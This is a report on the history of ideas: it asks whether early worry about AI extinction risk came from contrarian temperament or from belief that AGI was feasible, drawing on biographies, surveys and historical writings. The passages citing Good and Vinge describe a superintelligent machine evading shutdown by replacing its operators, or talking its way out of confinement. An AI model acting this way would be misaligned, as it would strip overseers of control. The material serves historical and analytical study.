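# Why AI risk was noticed early: contrarian temperament or belief that AGI was feasible

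## Who worried about AI early, and what has to be explained

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most or all intellectual tasks at least as well as a human. Governments and AI companies now openly discuss the risk that such systems could drive humans extinct or take control from them for good. From the late 1990s to the mid-2010s, the people who discussed that risk at length were few, and they mostly did it on mailing lists and blogs. Why they came to it before most of the people who were building AI is a question about the history of ideas, but it also bears on how far to trust their other opinions. (The word "noticed" grants that there was something to notice. One can ask why they believed in the danger early without settling whether they were right.)

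In this report, "AI risk" means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control caused by AI, as it did for the early worriers, and not other harms such as biased software or lost jobs. This is close to the concern of "AI existential safety" in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023), which covers harms from AI that matter morally at least as much as human extinction would. The early period runs from roughly 1996 to 2014, before the worry had the support of well-known AI researchers and large funders.

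### The people and the dates

The fullest account of these years is *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), which Luke Muehlhauser wrote while running the Singularity Institute, the non-profit at the centre of the story. He admits that Eliezer Yudkowsky gets the longest treatment because the two worked together, but the dates are still useful.

The extropians list, an email discussion group for people who hoped to use technology to go beyond human biological limits, opened in 1991. Much of what its members argued about came from Vernor Vinge, a novelist and professor of computer science. In his 1992 novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a superintelligent AI threatens a galactic civilisation, and his 1993 essay popularised the "singularity", a point at which technological progress becomes too rapid to comprehend. Robin Hanson, now an economist, joined the list when it started, and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish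 philosopher, joined in 1995. Eliezer Yudkowsky also took part, and "Staring into the Singularity", which he wrote in 1996 at the age of 17, got him a good deal of attention there.

This was a small world. In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's essay, Yudkowsky among them, and 13 did.

In May 2000, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute (a nanotechnology group), Yudkowsky talked with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel about launching an organisation. That July he formed the Singularity Institute to build safe advanced AI. It turned to warning about AI only later. Around the same time he started his own mailing list, SL4. In 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, a long document on designing an AGI whose goals would stay good for humans. By Muehlhauser's own description, for years the Institute did little more than support Yudkowsky's research.

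Bostrom took a more academic route. In 1998 he published "How Long Before Superintelligence?", using "superintelligence" to mean an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He published a paper on human extinction scenarios in 2002 and became founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005.

Money and readers came slowly. In February 2006 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who had posted on the early lists, gave the Singularity Institute $100,000. The wiki page *Timeline of AI safety* names him and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the key funders of those years. The Institute began an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2006. Over the next three years Yudkowsky blogged almost daily about reasoning and AI, first on *Overcoming Bias* and then on its offshoot *Less Wrong*. Still, in March 2012 Muehlhauser counted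 only two major research institutes in the world that focused largely on threats to human survival, his own and Bostrom's.

Some people outside this circle had said similar things to larger audiences. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics, predicted in a 1997 book that machines would overtake humans within a couple of decades and threaten their existence. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology endangered the human species, and many readers dismissed him as a "Neo-Luddite". The idea is older still, and Muehlhauser's companion post, *A Timeline of Early Ideas and Arguments* (2012), starts with Samuel Butler in 1863. So the members of the mailing-list circle were neither the first nor the only people to worry about AI. The question is why they took up the worry, stayed with it for two decades and built organisations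 around it when hardly anyone else did.

The isolation ended in 2014. That April the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Stuart Russell published a joint article on AI risk. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir of twelve years of arguing about the subject, describes the article as the first loud attempt to raise public awareness. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Burden and colleagues treat as the close of an era, followed within months, and in October Elon Musk compared AI development to "summoning the demon". The wiki timeline puts the break in 2013, at the start of the period in which the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but the one-year difference matters little.

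### Who they were by training

Judging by their biographies, the people who worried about AI first were probably not the people who knew most about computers. Yudkowsky had no formal education after high school. Hanson studied physics and the philosophy of science, worked on artificial intelligence for Lockheed and NASA, then took a doctorate in social science and became an economist. Bostrom's first degree covered philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI, and he went on to study physics and computational neuroscience before finishing a doctorate at the London School of Economics. Two of the three had some contact with AI as a field, but none of them made a career in a computer science department.

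A reader of Muehlhauser's history asked him to mention that Vinge was more than a novelist, because people so often dismissed AI risk as science fiction and the label did not help. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had never written a practical AI program, and claimed that mainstream AI developers saw him as bright but full of wrong intuitions. This evidence is thin, since it comes from blog comments and covers only three people, chosen by a colleague. Still, it suggests that the people who worried early about AI were outsiders to the AI profession, and either explanation has to account for that.

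### Four steps in noticing a danger

"Noticing AI risk" sounds like a single event. It is easier to test explanations of it after breaking it into four steps:

1. thinking that AGI is feasible, and soon enough to matter;
2. seeing that AGI could be dangerous;
3. judging the danger worth acting on, with money or with a career;
4. saying so in public.

People stopped short of serious concern about AI at different points. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote a book about the ways humanity might end, so he was willing to consider grim possibilities. But Burden and colleagues report that he placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of "the visionary fringe", and likened belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture. His doubts were about feasibility. Kurzweil had no such doubts, and dates the singularity to 2045. His 2005 bestseller has a chapter on threats to human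 existence, but Muehlhauser found its treatment of AI risk cursory.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, is the best-documented case of someone who took AI risk seriously but stopped short of acting on it. In June 2010 he answered readers who had asked whether they should donate to the Singularity Institute. He had learned about the subject from *Less Wrong*, *Overcoming Bias* and conversations with Michael Vassar, then the Institute's president. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off any discussion of them, but that he did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for a donor to do good.

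Karnofsky gave his reasons in the comments that summer. One reader, Paul Crowley, asked how any charity that helps people alive today could match one that lowered the risk of extinction even slightly. Karnofsky agreed with the principle if taken literally, but he saw an "enormous gulf" between it and the existing charities, because no proposal he had heard seemed likely to improve humanity's chances by more than ordinary good works would. He was also bothered that the arguments for giving to such causes would have sounded about as good whatever the facts about the world, the plans and the people carrying them out.

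Nick Beckstead, another commenter, replied that people don't think it foolish to vote in a swing state, where one vote has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an American presidential election, so it need not be foolish to pay for a 1 in 10 million chance of cutting the risk of extinction by 1%. Karnofsky answered that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure, but that he had no sense of the probability in this case and thought it a mistake to invest without one. In January 2012 he said that he still held every part of his 2010 view.

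None of this depends on when AGI will arrive, which the post does not address. Karnofsky accepted that the danger was real and said so under his organisation's name while others were laughing, but he withheld the recommendation. Seeing a danger is therefore separate from judging that one can usefully act on it, and his willingness to take an odd subject seriously in public did not lead him to that judgment. He complained that supporters gave too little weight to his reservations and that most non-supporters were too dismissive.

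The laughter matters for the last step. Katja Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, disputed Yudkowsky's claim that there will be no "fire alarm" for AGI, meaning no event that lets people react without looking foolish. She doubted that people usually wait for such alarms, even when embarrassment holds a group back. She thought they more likely wait for evidence to accumulate, for discussion to grow, and for "brave people calling the problem early". This is her judgement, not a measurement, but if it is right, somebody has to go first and risk embarrassment, and personality could plausibly decide who.

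### The two explanations

According to the temperament explanation, some people noticed AI risk early because they were contrarians, consistently willing to hold and voice views that most people, or most experts, reject. On this account, others met the same ideas but either found them too strange to believe or kept their agreement to themselves.

According to the feasibility explanation, taking near-term AGI seriously was enough to make people notice the risk, and few people worried because few took near-term AGI seriously. Its proponents most often cite the Singularity Institute, whose founder set out to build AGI and ended up warning against it.

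The small number of early worriers doesn't show whether the feasibility or the temperament explanation is right, because either could produce it. To warn the public, people who hear the argument must think AGI feasible soon, see the danger, judge it worth acting on, and speak up. The number of public worriers is the number who hear the argument multiplied, at each step, by the share of those remaining who pass it. Suppose, with made-up figures, that only 1% think AGI feasible soon and 80% pass each later step. About 5 people in 1,000 then warn the public, as in the feasibility explanation. The result is the same if 40% think AGI feasible soon, 80% of those see the danger, and 80% of those judge it worth acting on, but only 2% of the remainder speak up. This second case is one version of the temperament explanation, and in it about a quarter of the audience privately agrees but keeps quiet.

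The figures make the two explanations look more separate than they are. In the 1990s, believing that AGI might come soon was itself eccentric, so contrarians were probably over-represented among the people who believed it. A defender of the temperament explanation can therefore argue that belief in feasibility was a product of personality too. The explanations differ in what they predict about an entirely conventional person who became convinced in, say, 2000 that AGI would arrive within a few decades. The feasibility explanation predicts that she would worry and soon say so, while the temperament explanation predicts that she would either not worry or keep her worry to herself.

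Neither explanation has to account for who had the idea first. Muehlhauser concluded from his timeline that the ideas about AI risk did not spring from "a Few Great Men" but changed gradually as they passed from mind to mind over many decades. When a reader asked whether such history was worth writing, he said one reason was that it would help predict how often people reach conclusions about AI risk independently. That frequency matters here too, because if people with little in common except a belief that AGI was feasible kept arriving at the same worry unprompted, there would be less for personality to explain.

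Both explanations have been around for years, but people have argued them piecemeal, usually in the middle of some other dispute. One such dispute is over whether Yudkowsky and his allies sped up the technology they feared. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, a forum post written in reply to people who blame them for that, describes a world in which Yudkowsky never talked to Bostrom, to Demis Hassabis of DeepMind or to Sam Altman of OpenAI. The post objects that people who discuss such alternatives seem to assume safety would always have been a focus. In the same imagined world, nobody takes AGI seriously outside far-future science fiction. Because the post removes both the unusual individuals and the belief that AGI was feasible, even a reader who finds the story entirely plausible cannot tell from it which of the two explains the early concern about AI.

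## The case that a contrarian temperament explains it

The people who worried early about AI risk put their short argument on the public internet, where many clever people read it and carried on as before. The temperament explanation starts from this fact. If knowledge and intelligence don't explain who worried, something else must, and the obvious candidate is a willingness to follow an argument to an alarming conclusion before anyone respectable has done so.

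### A short argument and some clever people who shrugged

Yudkowsky once summed up the danger by saying that an AI could kill people without hating them, because their bodies contain atoms it could use for something else. The fuller argument is that a machine much better than humans at achieving its goals will use whatever resources are in reach, and unless its builders manage to give it goals that include human welfare, it will have no reason to leave alone the resources humans need. People can dispute every part of this, but it takes about a minute to follow and requires no mathematics.

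A commenter on *Less Wrong* guessed that some people take the case for AI risk seriously because they have a "natural immunity to peer pressure", perhaps even a love of being contrarian for its own sake. The commenter was replying to an organiser of workshops on clear thinking, who had wanted to teach Bayes's theorem (the rule for revising a probability given new evidence) partly because it seemed to help people follow the argument. The commenter recalled accepting it at once, some fifteen years earlier, after reading a short story about postage stamps and without knowing anything about Bayes. Intelligence didn't seem to the commenter to matter much either, since some "really quite dim people" grasped such ideas immediately, while very clever ones couldn't say what was wrong with the argument and still couldn't take it seriously.

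That is one person's flattering self-description, and a critic could reasonably reply that failing to find the flaw in an argument doesn't oblige anyone to believe it. Most people can't find the flaw in a clever design for a perpetual motion machine, but they are right not to invest in it. Karnofsky showed a more careful version of the same caution when he distrusted arguments that would sound good whatever the facts were.

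Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, is a better-documented example of a clever person who was not much concerned about AI risk. In 2019 he wrote *Book Review*, a post about Tom Chivers's book on the rationalists (the community that grew up around *Less Wrong*). He recalled that he had known Hanson since about 2004 and Yudkowsky since about 2006, and that they often responded to one another on their blogs. In all that time he never ranked runaway AI among humanity's more urgent threats. He thought it was a distraction from climate catastrophe, and he was repelled by what he saw as the cultish side of the rationalists.

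By 2019 Aaronson had moved closer to the rationalists, for reasons that had little to do with AI. They had stood by him when other bloggers attacked him over a personal comment in 2014, though he admitted that their support was not evidence about whether anyone would build a dangerous AI. The blogger Scott Alexander had won the community a large mainstream readership, which made it harder to call the group cultish. Aaronson also found some of the new research papers on AI risk interesting, and his former student Paul Christiano had left quantum computing to work on the subject.

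All this fits the temperament explanation, because it shows a very able man judging a community partly by how its members behaved and who else read them. But another reason he gave was about feasibility. Progress in deep learning had made human-level AI within his lifetime seem like a real possibility to him. Even then, he didn't know whether AI would threaten civilisation in the next 500 years, so his opinion of the community had improved more than his confidence in its conclusion.

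### Waiting for company

If temperament kept most people from worrying about AI risk, some of them should be able to describe its effect from their own experience. Two of them have tried to do so, both from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.

The journalist Dylan Matthews went to an effective altruism conference in 2015 expecting to hear about malaria nets and caged hens, and found that most conversations were about AI. He wrote an article for *Vox* arguing that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was diverting a valuable movement. In his 2026 essay *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews says he was wrong and tries to work out why. Few people shared the worry, and he assumed that more of the mainstream would have responded to a danger on that scale, with computer scientists issuing joint statements as climate scientists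 had, and banks and insurers making preparations. He was also biased against anything that sounded like "futurism", though he doubts he could have put that into words then. He could think about self-driving cars because companies were already testing them, but an AI that could outsmart a human seemed like a different kind of thing.

His reasoning had some merit. Experts' silence is evidence, and how much it should count depends on how likely they would be to speak up about a real danger. For example, someone might start out thinking there is a 10% chance that the danger is real (the figures are made up), and expect mainstream institutions to raise the alarm 80% of the time when a danger is real and 5% of the time when it isn't. Their silence should then lower her estimate to about 2%. If she instead expects them to raise the alarm about a real danger only 20% of the time, their silence should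 lower her estimate only to about 9%.

So part of what looks like a contrarian's courage may be a low opinion of institutions. Matthews himself now thinks those institutions are worse at prediction than he had supposed, or less interested in it. A defender of the temperament explanation could reply that distrust of institutions is a lasting trait in some people. It may be, but it is also a belief that people can acquire by watching institutions fail.

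Matthews's essay is limited as evidence because he was recalling his state of mind eleven years later and now works for a large funder of AI safety research. The conference also took place just after the early period, and its main panel included Stuart Russell, so Matthews dismissed the worry even though some respected people already shared it. A larger problem is that he mostly describes doubting that the technology would arrive. An advocate of the feasibility explanation would say he didn't worry because he didn't believe in AGI. The essay supports that reading, but it also supports the further claim that the temperament explanation requires, which is that he didn't believe in AGI because hardly anyone he respected did.

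Julia Wise, who works on building the effective altruism community, is a more useful witness because she accepted from the start that AI could be dangerous. She met the idea on *Less Wrong* in the summer of 2011 and could see how AI with the wrong goals "might be the end of everything". But she was devoted to global health and didn't want another cause competing for its money. The only way to help with AI seemed to be donating to the Singularity Institute, and she couldn't tell what good that would do. She also told herself that the end of everything might not be so bad, given how much suffering there is. And the people who worried about AI all seemed to be "California tech guys", which wasn't her culture.

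In 2017 a colleague of Wise's who had been a civil rights lawyer in Detroit talked to some old friends from an early version of the Institute and became alarmed about how soon AGI might come. Wise felt that this colleague was one of her own people, and she began to take the matter seriously. She now thinks the annoyance she used to feel at "AI people" was the clue that group identity was influencing her.

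By 2017 there were also more projects to support, including policy work that Wise found easier to understand, and the colleague's news was about timing, which is again a question of feasibility. Still, she had known the essential argument for six years, and by her account the messenger made the difference. If many people were like her, someone who didn't need such a messenger would have had a head start of years.

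### The correct contrarian cluster

Both accounts explain why people held back, but neither shows that the people who went ahead had a different character. Yudkowsky sketched a theory of such a character in a 2009 blog post, *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*.

He asked whether a person who believes that someone rigged the World Trade Center with explosives is more likely than average to believe in homeopathy. He thought so, though he had no experiment to cite. He supposed that persistent character traits make some people more willing to state contrarian views, so anyone who holds one such view probably holds others. He called this general tendency the "c-factor". He allowed that it would break down on closer inspection, since people on the far left don't usually hold the contrarian views of the far right, and defying common sense may require different traits than defying the establishment.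 He also said there would be no c-factor if a statistical analysis of contrarian ideas found only separate ideological clusters that didn't correlate with each other.

Yudkowsky hoped to find a smaller cluster within the contrarian one, made up of people who are contrarian and right. His example was the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. One person might accept it after learning the physics and thinking carefully about which experts to trust, while another might accept it because they like the thought that everything imaginable exists somewhere. Yudkowsky expected the first person to be an atheist and the second to be likely to buy homeopathic remedies. Because both accept many-worlds, only their answers to other questions can distinguish them.

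He proposed to look for the smaller cluster with a poll. He would ask ten thousand educated people about a long list of contrarian views, include a few questions whose answers are certain, and see which other opinions were more common among people who got those questions right. If those people were unusually likely to believe in cold fusion, he would reconsider it.

He suggested analyzing the answers with singular value decomposition. This method takes a table with a row for each person and a column for each question, and finds the few hidden dimensions that best reproduce it. A c-factor would appear as a single dimension on which unorthodox answers about medicine, physics and politics all score highly. If each subject needed its own dimension, that would count against the idea. Yudkowsky had never heard of anyone running such a poll.

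The anchors are the weak point, because choosing them requires knowing who is right. Yudkowsky's were atheism, many-worlds and the rejection of "p-zombies", imaginary beings physically identical to humans but without consciousness. Physicists still disagree about many-worlds, and a reader who taught at a college objected that people who can't follow the mathematics should defer to polls of experts. The reply was that anchors have to be true but needn't be easy. Yudkowsky conceded that his three anchors had more in common with each other than with, say, the science of diet. A poll built on them might therefore pick out people with a taste for abstract logic, whose judgement on other subjects could be no better than anyone else's.

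He didn't claim AI as a success for the theory. He thought the strongest outward sign of a correct contrarian is the complaint that a field has ignored its own experimental evidence for decades, and he noted that he couldn't make that complaint about AI. But the theory obviously applies to the people who worried about AI early. A contrarian streak would explain why they were willing to hold a strange view, but their choice of this one would have to be explained by whatever keeps a contrarian from also believing in homeopathy.

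### What the personality surveys found

Nobody seems to have given a personality test to the mailing-list circle of the 1990s. The closest evidence from inside the early period is the reader survey of *Less Wrong*. *2012 Survey Results* (2012) reports 1,090 responses in 2011 and 1,195 in 2012, about half of the latter from people who read the site without posting. The 2012 questionnaire asked for respondents' Myers-Briggs type, a popular classification of people into sixteen personalities. One reader found that the distribution resembled that of Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, and in many respects reversed that of the general population. The readers were therefore unusual, but Myers-Briggs doesn't measure willingness to defy one's peers, and findings about blog readers may not apply to people who founded institutes.

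Better tests came a decade later, from people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what humans intend. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) covered roughly 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists. AE Studio, which does alignment research itself, recruited them through posts on *Less Wrong* and the Effective Altruism Forum and promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. The questionnaire used the Big Five, the personality model psychologists trust most, which scores people on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (sensitivity to negative emotion).

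If contrarians are drawn to AI risk, the alignment researchers should be low in agreeableness above all, since low scorers are more competitive and sceptical in dealing with others. They scored slightly below the general population, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The effective altruists scored significantly above the general population, and the gap between the two groups was also significant (t = 3.07, p = 0.002). Given samples of about 125 and 250, that is a modest difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation.

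Other results fit the contrarian picture better. Both groups scored significantly higher than the population on openness, and both put little value on tradition and authority. But fewer than 15% in either group showed a strong taste for risk. Both also scored higher on neuroticism, and AE Studio suggested that sensitivity to negative emotion might be part of what attracts people to these causes. That would also be an explanation based on temperament, but the relevant trait would be a tendency to worry rather than contrarianism.

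The comparison with the general population is weak because the baseline appears to have been a sample from Brazil, while the respondents were volunteers from two English-language forums. A critic replying to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the effective altruists in the sample were not typical of their movement either. AE Studio had found them less enthusiastic about AI risk as a cause than about global health and animal welfare. In the critic's much larger surveys, respondents rated AI risk almost as highly as global poverty and well above animal welfare.

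A 2018 survey of effective altruists found the opposite result for neuroticism. Men in their twenties, a large part of the movement, scored about 0.4 standard deviations lower than men of the same age in the general population. The two surveys were six years apart and used different tests, so the disagreement may mean little, but it makes it hard to associate the movement with any one personality.

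The 2018 data also allow a more direct test, by checking whether personality predicts who within the movement cares about AI. *Correlations between cause prioritization and the Big Five* used answers from nearly 1,200 people, and for each cause compared those who called it the top priority with those who would give it nothing. The author made three predictions in advance, including that people who put AI safety first would score higher on openness, and all three failed. David Moss, who works on the survey, said he had run the analysis on the full range of answers and found mostly null results. Only one association with long-term causes in general (AI, pandemics, nuclear war and the like) survived corrections, and it was weak: people who put those causes first were slightly less inclined to imagine things from other people's point of view.

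These failures are weak evidence against the temperament explanation. The test had only two questions per trait, and Moss warned that such short forms are often unreliable. Unreliability shrinks correlations in proportion to the square root of the test's reliability, so with a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.30 would be measured as about 0.21. Effective altruists also resemble one another. If nearly all of them are open to strange ideas, openness can't explain much about which strange idea each one prefers, even if it explains why they joined.

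Research on the wider public is more recent but less relevant. *GAAIS-J*, a Japanese study from 2025, found that negative attitudes to generative AI were correlated with lower agreeableness (−0.22), lower openness (−0.19) and higher neuroticism (0.14). The agreeableness result fits the temperament explanation, but the openness result runs against it. All three correlations are small, and they concern general attitudes to AI, which don't separate dislike of chatbots from fear of extinction. *Suspicious of AI?* (2025) examined beliefs rather than traits. It found that people who saw AI as more autonomous were more inclined to believe conspiracy theories about it, mostly because they saw it as a greater threat to society. If the same is true of fear of AI in general, people's beliefs about what AI can do matter as well as their temperament.

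A readiness to expect catastrophe isn't unusual either. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* describes research by Matthew Billet, a psychologist there, who found that belief in the end of the world is surprisingly common across America. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, adds that the details of such beliefs affect whether people want to prevent a threat, such as AI, or ignore it. So the early worriers stood out because they expected catastrophe from a machine and thought that someone should do research to prevent it.

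None of these results concerns autism or other kinds of neurodiversity, which people sometimes offer as the real source of the contrarian streak. (The *Less Wrong* commenter wondered aloud about a "brain malformation".)

Even much better personality data of this sort would describe later recruits, not the people who noticed AI risk early. Most of AE Studio's alignment researchers were under 30 in 2024, so they were under 20 when the early period ended, and about 60% had been in the field for less than two years. They joined a community that already had jobs, funding and a literature. A newcomer in 2022 could take up AI risk by agreeing with admired friends, which is nearly the opposite of what the founders did according to the temperament explanation. The founders may have been far more disagreeable than their successors, and these surveys would not show it. The same problem affects the newest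 and largest dataset from in and around the rationalist community. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports 5,975 responses from readers of Scott Alexander's blog, about 5,500 of which anyone can analyse. It would be a reasonable place to start looking for a c-factor, but it can't show whether founders such as Bostrom were contrarian in 1998.

### Contrarians are often wrong

An obvious objection is that people with this temperament believe all sorts of things. Matthews praises the community's foresight about AI but also points to the Extropians, whose track record Maxwell Tabarrok has examined, as a case of the same kind of speculation "going badly wrong". Wise recalls that *Less Wrong* in 2011 was also very keen on cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later, and thinks it right that cryonics gets much less attention than AI safety. The commenter who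 credited immunity to peer pressure had been convinced just as instantly about global warming and asteroids, but also about overpopulation. The mass famines that many people confidently predicted in the 1960s never came.

The worriers' arguments about the details of AI itself have also had gaps. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* says that supporters of a fast take-off, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a very short time, had left many counter-arguments unanswered. Once other people published those counter-arguments, a number of readers became much more sympathetic to a slower path. The post doesn't claim that there is now a consensus against a fast take-off.

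A defender of the temperament explanation can accept all of this, because the explanation is about who noticed an idea and doesn't require them to have been reliable. It predicts a mixed record, since people who will follow an argument without social support will sometimes follow a bad one. If a group's only unpopular opinion were a correct one about AI, good information would seem a better explanation than temperament.

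But if, as this reply implies, contrarians scatter across homeopathy, cold fusion and the World Trade Center, their temperament can't explain why these particular contrarians settled on AI. They must also have come across the idea and found it technically believable, which is where the feasibility explanation comes in. Which explanation is right also affects how far to trust them. Matthews now trusts the people who predicted transformative AI "much, much more", while calling this a blunt heuristic. Their early concern justifies that extra trust only if it came from good judgement, because a taste for unpopular conclusions that happened to be right once is little reason to believe their next prediction.

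### A name for holding an unpopular view?

The more serious worry is that the explanation is circular. If "contrarian" just means someone who holds views that most people reject, then anyone who thought in the 1990s that AI might wipe out humanity was a contrarian, because most people rejected that idea. Calling them contrarians would not explain why they noticed the risk.

A defender of this explanation needs a sign of the temperament other than the opinion about AI. The c-factor would be one such sign, so it matters that Yudkowsky said what would refute it. If people who worried early about AI held more unpopular views on subjects unrelated to technology, such as nutrition or history, than similar people did, "contrarian" would describe something real about them. A test of how readily they gave in to a group, ideally taken before they had heard of AI risk, would be better evidence. Neither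 kind of evidence exists for these people.

The remaining evidence is biographical, and it is mixed. Yudkowsky was largely self-taught and worked out his ideas in public, which fits someone who cares little what others think. Hanson and Bostrom have doctorates and look more conventional. It is also easy to find signs of nonconformity in a person's life once you know how things turned out.

Wise's story suggests a further difficulty. She changed her mind when someone from her own circle did, but the early worriers had a circle too. It was normal on the extropians list to discuss minds far beyond the human, so a member could take the subject seriously without losing the respect of the people whose opinion he probably cared about most. He might have been as sensitive to his peers as Wise was to hers, but had different peers.

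A defender of the temperament explanation can answer that people had to choose to join such a list, and that holding to its ideas for two decades while most others mocked or ignored them took more stubbornness than most people have. This is plausible, but joining may show only that someone already shared the list's hopes for technology. People who were willing to disagree with their own friends would be better evidence of a contrarian temperament.

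## The case that believing AGI was feasible explains it

The feasibility explanation credits the early worriers with an unusual belief about AGI and a fairly ordinary conclusion drawn from it.

### The argument, premise by premise

The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A machine more capable than humans at most intellectual tasks would hold great power over them.
2. Its makers may fail to give it the right aims.
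3. So anyone who expects such a machine soon has reason to ask what it will do, and to worry about the answer.
4. In the early period, few people expected such a machine soon.

The claim about power starts from the idea that humans control so much of the world because they are good at planning and invention. Power also takes money, factories and armies, which a clever machine would lack at first, but people might hand these over willingly. Muehlhauser's timeline quotes a writer named Cade, who argued in 1966 that any government that had paid for a superhuman machine would want to use it for major decisions of national policy. Withholding information from the machine would make its advice worse, but a government that withheld nothing would virtually have surrendered control of the country.

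The claim about aims holds even if the makers are careful and well-meaning. In Jack Williamson's 1947 novelette "With Folded Hands", machines ordered to serve people and guard them from harm interfere in every part of human life and lobotomise anyone who resists. The philosopher Laszlo Versenyi wrote in 1974 that robots would be perfectly safe only if we knew all our own purposes exactly, including future ones. The claim is hard to deny because it is only that the makers *may* fail.

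Someone can take AI risk seriously without thinking AGI will probably arrive soon. The British statistician I. J. Good argued in 1970 that even a small chance of AGI arriving soon deserved attention, because its effects would be so enormous. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving within 30 years, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. That implies a 1 in 200 chance of catastrophe, which seems worth looking into.

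The argument is weakest where it assumes that people who have a reason to do something will do it. Many people with good reason to write a will never write one. The premises concern only what someone who expects AGI ought to ask. To explain the history, a defender has to add that most people who expected AGI would in fact have asked, and would have taken the answer seriously.

If this explanation is right, few people raised the risk early because few expected AGI, and the others were silent out of disbelief rather than timidity. Yarrow Bouchard is a recent example of a disbeliever who is not timid. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* (2025), Bouchard's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised a community in which concern about AI is normal. Bouchard said in the comments that only "masochism" made it possible to keep posting there. Bouchard put the chance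 of AGI within a decade at much less than 0.05%, and added that nobody can usefully prepare for a machine when the science needed to build it is still unknown. Bouchard readily defies the community but doesn't worry about AI, because Bouchard doesn't expect AGI. The feasibility explanation predicts this, though it is only one person's case, from long after the early period.

### Warnings from Butler to Vinge

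Besides the Singularity Institute, supporters can cite people from much earlier who thought about powerful machines, often for some other purpose, and came to a similar worry.

Samuel Butler was in his twenties and farming sheep in New Zealand when he published "Darwin among the Machines" in 1863. Applying the theory of evolution to machines, he argued that people were constantly giving them more power and more ability to regulate themselves. Self-regulation would do for machines what intellect had done for humans, and "in the course of ages" humans would find themselves the inferior race. He proposed immediately destroying every machine, though it is hard to tell how seriously he meant it.

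George Eliot took up the idea sixteen years later in "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter of *Impressions of Theophrastus Such*. David Gross (2025) reprinted it on *Less Wrong* as *AI Doomerism in 1879* because he was surprised by how well it anticipated modern fears. The narrator, Theophrastus, has watched a machine at the Bank of England weigh gold coins and reject the bad ones. His friend Trost is pleased that machines will soon do all the unpleasant work. Theophrastus replies that if machines need less and less tending, as Trost maintains, they may one day feed, repair and reproduce themselves, and natural selection "must drive men altogether out of the field".

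Trost answers that machines are extensions of the human body and depend on people to build, supply and read them: "When we cease, they cease." So the two friends disagree mainly about feasibility, or what machines could ever do. Theophrastus reaches his alarming conclusion by extending an optimist's forecast. The literary scholar Helen Small, in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Eliot was less prescient about machine intelligence than about how people would argue over it.

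Yet Theophrastus also gives an explanation based on temperament. He says that the more energy a being has, the harder it must find it to conceive of its own death, so a feeble person like himself can imagine humanity's replacement better than the vigorous Trost can. He says the ideas have settled among his "melancholy fancies". This temperament is gloomy rather than contrarian, and Small observes that the narrator mocks contrarianism elsewhere in the book. One can also follow the whole argument without believing it. When Trost angrily asks whose premises these are, Theophrastus answers that "Nobody really holds them" and compares them to walking on one's head for a show, as opposed to running away from an explosion.

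Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, believed that machines could think. In a 1951 talk he described how they might learn and improve, and concluded that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He said people should therefore expect the machines to take control at some stage.

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in a 1960 article in *Science* that if people use a machine whose operation they can't effectively interrupt, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. His examples included programs that had learned to play draughts. He didn't need to believe AGI was feasible to see that a machine might pursue the wrong goal, though AGI would make the consequences of such a mistake far larger.

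Good wrote in 1959 that a good enough machine could design a better one, which would start an "explosion" of progress, and that the result might be utopia or "the extermination of the human race". He thought the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. His better-known 1965 paper defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

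In 1970 Good responded to the suggestion that people could switch such a machine off. He said it could recommend its own operators and make sure they were well paid, then replace them with robots. He concluded that its makers would have to consider its "motivation", as voters should with politicians. He wanted an association to study the subject and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

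In a 1993 essay, Vernor Vinge considered locking up a superintelligence. He asked readers to imagine being the prisoner, with captors who thought a million times more slowly, so that a year of thinking for the prisoner would pass in about half a minute for the captors. Vinge thought that within a few subjective years, the prisoner could offer "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

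Two years later the worry appeared in the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In a short section of the last chapter, headed "What if we do succeed?", they remark that the question sometimes leaves AI researchers confused. This confusion seems odd for people working towards AGI, but less so if most of them thought success was far off.

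### How much repeated discovery proves

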